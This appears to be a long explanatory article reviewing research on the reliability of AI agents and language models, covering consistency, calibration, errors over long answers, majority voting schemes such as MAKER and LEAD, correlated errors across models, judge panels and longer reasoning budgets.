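| Below 30% | 3 | 24% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 44% to 62% | 6 | 51% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 66% to 80% | 6 | 75% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Reliability scores rise less than accuracy partly because most agents already score close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats, which leaves those scores little room to rise. It is fairer to compare how far each measure falls short of a perfect score. From the bottom group to the top, the error rate falls by two thirds, from 76% to 25%, and the shortfall in reliability falls by just under half, from 0.28 to 0.15. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

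### Consistency

The middle group in the table is the least consistent because an agent that always fails also counts as consistent. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2% both score 0.84 for outcome consistency. The lowest possible score also rises as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 80% accuracy can't score below 0.36, and one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96.

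The scores can also be used to estimate how many failures are random. If an agent's accuracy is A and its outcome consistency over five runs is C, the chance that a second run would succeed after a failed one is about

(5/4)·(1 − C)/(4(1 − A))

For the four most accurate agents on GAIA, between 76% and 84% of failures would happen again on a second run. The agents ran without deliberate randomness in word choice where the settings allowed it, which probably makes failures recur more often than in normal use. Still, two runs of the agent with 79.2% accuracy would give different outcomes on about one task in ten, which would be a problem for a service that should treat identical requests alike.

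Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA's harder questions, Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions, and most agents' costs became less predictable.

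Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a similar weakness on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best of 18 models, succeeding in all five runs on 52% of tasks, and several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s. Even with the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%. Toloka, a data-labelling company, has a commercial interest in such work, but its result fits the Princeton evidence that many failures recur.

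### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination both concern an agent's stated confidence, but an agent can do well on one and poorly on the other. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its discrimination is only 0.5, no better than chance, because it reports the same confidence for the tasks it will fail as for those it will complete.

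Calibration improved between model generations. The dashboard's least accurate agent scored 0.36 for calibration, meaning its confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. The best-calibrated agent scored 0.93, a gap of seven points. Rabanser and colleagues note that early models were often overconfident, and that Claude models in particular later gave estimates much closer to their real success rates. They suggest that newer training methods reduce overconfidence.

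Rising accuracy could also explain much of the improvement in calibration. If every agent always claimed to be 85% confident, calibration would be 0.39 for an agent with 24% accuracy, 0.66 at 51% and 0.90 at 75%. The averages in the table are fairly close to these, at 0.45, 0.69 and 0.85. The group averages therefore don't show that the more accurate agents judge themselves better, since accuracy may have risen toward a level of confidence that was already high.

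Discrimination improved less. It rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination of all 15, at 0.57, while the least accurate scored 0.73. An alarm based on the most accurate agent's confidence would miss many of its errors or flag many correct answers. The researchers suggest that failures are easier to predict on τ-bench because its actions are more structured and the simulated customer reacts to mistakes.

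Individual agents' discrimination scores should be compared with caution because they rest on few failures. An agent with 80% accuracy fails about 33 of GAIA's 165 questions and about five of the 26 airline tasks. The scores also depend on the agent's own stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because anyone using a commercial model can apply it, and they acknowledge that other methods, such as training a separate system to predict failures, are more sophisticated.

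### Robustness and safety

Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when researchers reworded the instructions. Rewording cut one agent's accuracy on GAIA from 68.5% to about 53%, a prompt robustness of 0.77. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, possibly because an airline request leads to only a few sensible actions, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to a very different search. An error rate measured on one wording may therefore be too low for unsupervised use, because real users phrase requests in many ways.

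On safety, the newest models broke rules less often. Compliance on the dashboard ranged from 0.67 for the least accurate agent to 0.99 for the most accurate. In τ-bench, the most common violations were financial, such as refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect the scores. Even if the scores are accurate, 0.99 means a violation in one task out of a hundred, which is a high rate for an agent that issues refunds without human approval.

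### Whether separate reliability scores matter

Rabanser and colleagues argue that all these measures are useful because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One might fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They accept that the measures become redundant as accuracy approaches 100%, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can safely report full confidence, but they say current agents are far from that point.

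Their reply works for agents with 80% accuracy. It is less informative about very low error rates, because none of the tested agents came near 99% accuracy. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the other measures stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

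They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line extension of the preprint's trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. Their expectation is more plausible than a straight line, which would soon pass 100%, but it can't be tested with their data because no agent's overall reliability has reached 0.9 yet.

### Errors within a long answer

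The error rate can also change within a single answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) asked open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to write long factual texts, such as biographies. A Claude model split each text into claims and checked them against web searches or a fixed collection of web pages. A claim counted as an error if the evidence did not support it.

Errors generally became more common towards the end of an answer. Larger models started with far fewer errors, and the error rate at the start fell by up to 7 times with size. However, the paper also reports that "degradation" grew by up to 39 times. If h_start and h_end are the error rates at the start and end of an answer, then

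degradation = (h_end − h_start)/h_start

Both headline figures come from Qwen3 models writing biographies. The table shows the models used to measure the 39-fold increase. Its end rates are calculated from the other figures.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Errors at start | Errors at end | Degradation | Errors over whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 95% | 6% | 87% |
| 4 billion | 67% | 92% | 39% | 72% |
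| 8 billion | 42% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 36% | 127% | 33% |
| 32 billion | 14% | 45% | 230% | 35% |

The last column can fall outside the range between the start and end rates because it averages over all answers, while those rates come from a model of a typical answer.

The 39-fold increase arises mostly because degradation is measured relative to the starting error rate, which is lower in larger models. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts at 90% can't have degradation above 11%, while one that starts at 14% could reach about 600%. Chakrabarti also fitted straight lines to the same biographies. In these fits, the error rate rises over an answer by 7 percentage points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 24 for the 4-billion model and 22 for the 32-billion model. By that measure, degradation roughly tripled and then stopped growing with size.

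Total error, meaning the share of claims that were unsupported, still fell from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. It dropped from 91% to 35% on biographies, from 63% to 25% on LongFact++ (a set of open-ended factual prompts) and from 84% to 63% on WildHallucinations, which asks about things that came up in real chatbot conversations. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, however, it rose by 2 percentage points on biographies and 5 on WildHallucinations, though these tests covered only 64 topics and 48 subjects. The paper's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable is therefore misleading if reliability means the share of claims that are right. Its evidence does show that a model's accuracy at the start of an answer can be a poor guide to its accuracy at the end.

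This may be because writers, including language models, tend to put the best-known facts first and obscure details later, or because an early error leads to more errors. To separate the two explanations, Chakrabarti looked at answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics that a model knew nothing about. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, a claim was wrong 80% of the time after a wrong claim and 74% after a right one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 29%. Both rates fell with size, but errors clustered more. This only partly separates the explanations, because a single biography can still contain easy and hard stretches.

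An intervention gives stronger evidence that early errors cause later ones. A larger model watched a smaller one write, and compared the two models' probabilities for each possible next token:

δ = log p_M − log p_O

Here p_M is the smaller model's probability for a token and p_O is the larger model's. Where the models differed strongly, Chakrabarti reduced the variance of their disagreement, δ, but kept its average fixed. This made the smaller model less likely to pick tokens for which δ was unusually far from its average, and it cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. Word choice midway through an answer can therefore affect how many errors follow. But the method uses the larger model's probabilities at every such step, so it may also pass on some of the larger model's knowledge. Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such control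 could achieve, because an ordinary user would not have a better model available at every word.

Later errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, was 28% to 34% lower for errors that directly followed another error than for the first error in an answer. A detector based on disagreement would therefore tend to catch the first error and miss some of those that follow from it.

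In all these tests, the models wrote without looking anything up or reasoning first. Chakrabarti switched off reasoning in the models that have it. The leading models of 2026 can reason before answering and search for facts, and how their errors change over a long answer is still an open question.

### Size, release date and compute

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training compute. Larger models usually use more of it, but their developers may also change the data or the training method. Even models in the same family may come from different releases. In Chakrabarti's Llama comparison, the two smaller models come from release 3.2 and the largest from release 3.1. The two OLMo models also come from different releases.

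Comparisons between generations are even harder to interpret because inference compute also changes. A newer model's improvement could come from training, longer reasoning or both. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models, which use more computation per answer, were generally more reliable than other models. Artificial Analysis's figures also mix results from different effort settings.

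Release date is therefore a poor stand-in for compute. Suppose agents gained one nine of reliability every five and a half years. If training compute grew fourfold a year, that trend would fit the power law from the first section with an exponent of about 0.3, so each nine would take about 2,150 times as much compute. If compute grew only 2.3-fold a year, the exponent would be about 0.5, and each nine would take about 100 times as much. If better data or training methods produced part of the gain, compute alone would achieve less than in either calculation.

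## Experiments with repeated attempts and voting

Experiments can isolate the effect of inference compute, unlike comparisons between model generations. Researchers run one unchanged model several times on the same task and measure how the error rate changes. If no test or proof can identify a correct run, they can use voting, which selects the most common answer.

### How voting removes random errors

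Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of runs, its runs are independent, and its wrong runs all give the same answer. A majority vote is then wrong 2.8% of the time with three runs, 0.9% with five, and 0.3% with seven. Voting is even more accurate if the wrong runs give different answers, because the wrong votes are then split among them.

Fixing the number of votes in advance wastes compute, since most questions need only a few. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k voting. The model keeps answering until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each run is right with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

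1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by w + k votes to w. Its probability is p^(w+k)·(1 − p)^w. Flipping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w·(1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the flipped one, whatever w is, so the odds of a correct decision are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

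When each vote has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct result by nine. For a required lead of k votes, the average number of votes needed is about k/(2p − 1).

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong decision | Average votes | Chance that a million decisions are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | practically zero |
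| 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | practically zero |
| 6 | 0.0002% | 7.5 | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00002% | 8.8 | 81% |
| 8 | 0.000002% | 10 | 98% |

This is the exponential decline described in the first section. Each extra nine takes about 1.3 more votes per decision, but that number depends heavily on the accuracy of a single run. At p = 0.6, an extra nine takes about 28 more votes.

Longer tasks need only slightly more voting. At p = 0.9, a lead of 8 votes is enough for a 95% chance of completing a million steps, and a lead of 11 is enough for a billion.

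### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER to test this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle has three pegs, and the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell sharply to zero.

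MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each call contains the rules, the standard strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, and MAKER passes both to the next call. No call contains the earlier history, so the model never has to read a long record of its own work.

Voting also costs less when each call asks for fewer moves, because two answers agree only if every move in them matches. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, the paper's cost formula implies that the whole task costs about 2.7 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one, and about 22,000 times as much with 10,000.

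MAKER then votes on each move by the first-to-ahead-by-k rule. Before counting a vote, it discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples a new one. The researchers call this red-flagging. They had noticed that responses tend to ramble once the model's reasoning goes wrong. In one response, the model tried to move a disk that was underneath another, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeatedly contradicted itself until it reached the length limit.

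Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce repeated errors on the same step. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. The researchers counted many more such steps without red-flagging, and somewhat fewer when they discarded suspicious responses.

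To choose a model, the researchers first estimated the error rates of several on a random sample of steps. They could then project the cost of the full run:

cost ≈ c·s·k/(v·(2p − 1))

Here c is the cost of one call, s is the number of steps and v is the share of responses that pass the red-flag check. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000, and a lead of k = 3 was enough for a 95% chance of finishing without an error. That meant at least three calls per step, or over 3 million in total. This saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it made no mistakes and needed only one call per step.

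The system got all 1,048,575 moves right. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes this as the first error-free run of that length. If the error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000 on every step, the chance of finishing without an error would be about 99.9% with k = 3, 35% with k = 2 and practically zero without voting. After the first three rounds of votes, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

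Some steps were harder than others. Step 10,241, for example, took 18 rounds of voting. In a preliminary test, the researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But at the model's error rate, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could easily miss a few unusually hard steps among a million.

The sample answers for that step suggest that MAKER was somewhat lucky. In the wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and so moved the wrong disk. These answers all gave the same move, but some wrote the new position differently from others. MAKER counts votes for a move and position together, so the wrong answers split into two groups and the correct answer pulled ahead. The vote would have been closer if all the wrong answers had matched.

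The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known, each step is short and similar to the others, and a few lines of ordinary code could solve it. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan, as distinct from thinking of one. In a smaller experiment, they let the model break up multiplication problems by itself and vote on each part. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

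Cognizant concludes that splitting tasks into tiny steps makes reliability scale "where increasing model size alone cannot". The experiment supports this for tasks where the model's most common answer to every step is the right one. Cognizant states this condition in its paper and adds that one step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

### When more votes make the result worse

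If the model is right 45% of the time at such a step and gives a single wrong answer the other 55%, then by the same formula the vote is correct about 35% of the time at k = 3 and 20% at k = 7. A larger k uses more compute and makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If a million-step task has just one such step, the chance of completing the task correctly at k = 3 is at most about 35%, even if the model makes no errors at the other steps.

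Voting selects the right answer if that answer gets more votes than any single wrong one. This can happen even when a model is right less than half the time, as long as its wrong answers are scattered. For example, if the right answer gets 45% of the votes and eleven wrong answers get 5% each, the right answer wins with nine times as many votes as any other.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this often happens. Checkers Jumping has n red checkers and n blue ones in a row, with one empty cell between the colours. The aim is to swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the researchers put the strategy in the prompt and called the model separately for each step.

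They ran each step 25 times for the Towers of Hanoi and 50 times for Checkers Jumping to estimate its error rate. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most about 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, the models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini from n = 12 and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15.

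Most of the errors came from writing down the new position rather than choosing the move. The board contains long strings of identical letters, such as a row of R's for red checkers. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out an R, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Voting can't correct a miscount that most attempts share. With 32 votes per step, o4-mini was about as accurate as it was at writing down a move it had been told to make.

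Their remedy, LEAD, lets the model approach a hard step from an earlier position. It first prompts the model for the next step n times and accepts the answer if all n answers match. If any differ, LEAD has the model write out the next eight steps, starting from the current position and also from the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the step already taken. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote for the next step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

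Starting the sequence earlier can make a hard step much more accurate. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at n = 15 right half the time when the sequence started with that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Sequences that began correctly usually stayed correct, so it is useful to discard the contradictory ones.

The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the whole puzzle. The voting column uses MAKER's rule with k = 3 but without red-flagging.

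| Model | n | Moves | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
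| Qwen3-235B | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2's success rate rose and fell as the puzzle got longer. It was 20% at length 13, 100% at 14, 0% at 15, 96% at 16 and 0% at 17. Success depended on whether a puzzle of a given length contained a step that the model usually got wrong. If small random errors at every step had caused the failures, success would have fallen steadily with length.

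LEAD recovered much of the loss but used many more tokens. For o4-mini at n = 13, it used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for one call per step. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, it used 43.5 million tokens, 21 times as many as voting. LEAD also did worse than voting for Qwen3 at n = 14.

The n = 17 result required more runs. In the first stage of LEAD, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer on all 17 runs, so the system accepted it without looking ahead. The same thing happened with Qwen3 at n = 16. In both cases, the researchers increased the number of runs to 70 to make a unanimous wrong answer less likely. If a model makes the same mistake in 90% of independent runs, the chance that every run makes it is 17% with 17 runs and 0.06% with 70. More runs would not help if the model made the mistake every time.

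A simpler remedy might be to write the position differently. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but did not test, numbering the checkers or the cells so that the model doesn't have to copy long runs of identical letters. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one unlucky wording doesn't affect every run. Either change might turn a systematic error into a random one that voting can remove.

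### Mistakes that different models share

Another option is to take votes from different models, which Pushkin and Abbé suggest but did not try. They compared where several models made errors in Checkers Jumping with n = 13 and found that the models mostly struggled with different steps. A step that one model nearly always gets wrong may be easy for another, so a mixed vote might get it right.

On question-answering tests, models' errors overlap much more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which had 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Randomly chosen wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In the second set, which had 349 models and more answer options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for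 random choices.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for company and, where they knew it, for design. This would make voting among the best models less useful. However, errors in the answer key could account for some of the shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as its real ones disappear.

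A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

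Manrique and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The 15 models had an average error rate of about 25%. Voting cut this to 16%, a lower rate than 11 of the models had on their own, even though it gave equal weight to every model, including one that was only 57.7% accurate. Voting was useful for someone who did not know which model was best, but testing the models on a few hundred questions with known answers would have found one more accurate than the vote.

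For some of the questions that nearly every model missed, the models clearly lacked the necessary information. A few were about a document that was not in the prompt, and one was about a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. More votes can't supply missing information (see the theory section), but adding the document to the prompt might help with the questions about it.

### Panels of model judges

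Developers often use models to judge the outputs of other models, and some use a panel of several judges, hoping they will catch each other's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a single model's answers as the answer key for other models. They found that this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the judge's own.

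Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. To turn correlation into a number of effective votes, he used a formula from survey statistics:

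effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, with a wrong answer coded as 1 and a right one as 0. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel did little or no better than its best member on any of the four tests.

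| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Unanimous agreement was also less reliable than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. A system that accepted every unanimous answer would therefore let through hundreds of times more errors than the independence assumption predicts.

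Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. The other method was unstable, doing better on one test and worse than a simple majority on another.

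Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, because Kohli deliberately included as many with high human disagreement as with low. On those, nine models may agree on a reasonable interpretation that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has fixed correct answers. Most of the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer panels may be more or less correlated.

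### The floor on a vote

With correlated errors, adding models eventually stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived the level at which this happens for yes/no questions. They assume that all the models have the same error rate ε, and that each one's performance on a question depends on a hidden score:

Z = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξ

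U measures how easy the question is for all the models, ξ is noise that differs from model to model, and both follow the standard normal distribution. A model is wrong if its hidden score Z falls below a threshold, which is set so that this happens with probability ε. ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores.

With a great many models, the separate noise terms cancel out and only U matters. The vote is then wrong on questions that are hard enough for most of the models to fail. The researchers prove that the error rate approaches

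floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No other way of combining the answers can go below this floor.

The average measured correlation among 12 models was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on film reviews. The table shows the formula's results for those two values and for a much lower one.

| Error rate of one model | Floor at ρ = 0.2 | Floor at ρ = 0.55 | Floor at ρ = 0.9 |
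|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 4.2% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 0.00001% | 0.09% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | practically zero | 0.002% | 0.06% |

At a correlation of 0.9, voting among an unlimited number of models removes less than half of the errors in every row. At 0.55, it removes a little over half the errors of models that are 90% accurate, but more than 98% of the errors of models that are 99.9% accurate. If this were right, voting would become more effective as models improved.

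The result in the bottom rows depends on the bell curve, which makes extremely hard questions very rare. Turkmen and colleagues found that their statistical model matched the medical results well, including how often many language models failed at once. But those language models were wrong on about 17% to 34% of questions, so the match is weak evidence about error rates of 1% or below.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

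Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied questions that every model in a group gets wrong. If β is the share of all questions that are of this kind, a vote among the models can be right at most 1 − β of the time. The same limit applies to a router, a program that chooses one model to answer each question, because both methods can only pick from answers the models give.

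The average correlation between pairs of models is not enough to calculate β. Suppose three models each fail half of a set of questions, and any two of them fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. If the three are fully independent, they all fail together on an eighth of the questions, but with the same pairwise figures they could also all fail together on a quarter, or on none.

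Chen tested 67 language models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 competition maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A bell-curve model like the one used by Turkmen and colleagues, fitted to every pair of language models, predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. This gap grew with the number of language models. A different statistical model that allows for more joint failures predicted 2.6%.

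Seventeen problems is a small number, so the 95% confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may also have a wrong answer key, or correct answers in a form the automatic grader could not recognise. Even so, the result suggests that the bottom rows of the table above are unreliable as a forecast, because rare questions that every model gets wrong can set a floor on the error rate that pairwise correlations don't reveal.

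Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer, because with 67 models a few are likely to guess right. When Chen asked a set of hard science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. All the models also failed on 7.9% of programming problems, which were graded by running the code against tests.

Even below this limit, the available gain was hard to achieve. On a mixture of easier benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have scored 96.7%. Chen built four routers to predict which model to use. The best router captured 9% of that gain, with a confidence interval that included zero. Another captured none of it, and the other two did worse than always using the best model. When the leading models disagree, the wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which one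 is right.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Shared mistakes limit how much voting can help, so choosing models that make different mistakes should help. Turkmen and colleagues tested a method that adds one model at a time, choosing whichever gives the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical questions, a group of five models chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so only the group chosen for new information improved on it, and only slightly.

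Their method needs questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that does not. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them with a file-compression program. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x, and xy for the two texts joined together, the distance is

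(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)))/max(C(x), C(y))

The researchers then removed the part of this distance predictable from the texts' length and mix of characters. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their writing.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The link was modest but consistent, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in meaning. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers adjusted for the compression measure. Choosing models that express different opinions may therefore do little to improve reliability.

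They also used the measure to choose groups of five models from the roughly 500,000 possible combinations. A group gave an answer if at least three members agreed, and otherwise declined. The chosen groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. This is better evidence that diversity helps than a comparison in which the diverse group also contains stronger models.

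The gain is still small when measured in nines. Cutting errors by a tenth raises a system's accuracy from 99% to 99.1%, and it would take about 22 successive cuts of that size to add one nine and reach 99.9%. The comparison was also with other groups of five, so it doesn't show that a diverse group beats the best single model. The panels in Kohli's tests and the legal test mostly failed to do that.

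## Experiments with longer reasoning and verification

A model can also use extra inference compute on a single attempt by reasoning longer, calling tools and revising its work. A verifier can then reject attempts that fail a check, which avoids some of the problems of choosing an answer by vote.

### Longer reasoning

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger compute budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Most of the researchers were at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026.

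Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of a run grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it submitted equivalent answers three times in a row. Each model did every task ten times. In five runs it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

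The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced maths problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria). The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the largest that other testers typically use to the largest in this experiment. The last column, calculated from the others, converts each gain to a common scale.

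| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

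TerminalBench scores rose little because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the tested one, but all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores were flat for every model. Results on the other three benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier results from two hacking tests. In one, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and in the other, three of five were still improving at 100 million.

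Letting models submit more than once raised success on all five main benchmarks. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

These results count a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user without an answer key would not know which submission to use. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

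### Hard problems and rare errors

Even at the largest budgets, the six models failed an average of 33% to 58% of runs on the four benchmarks other than HealthBench. These error rates are for hard problems, so they are a poor guide to whether a model that gets 99.9% of easy tasks right could reach 99.99%.

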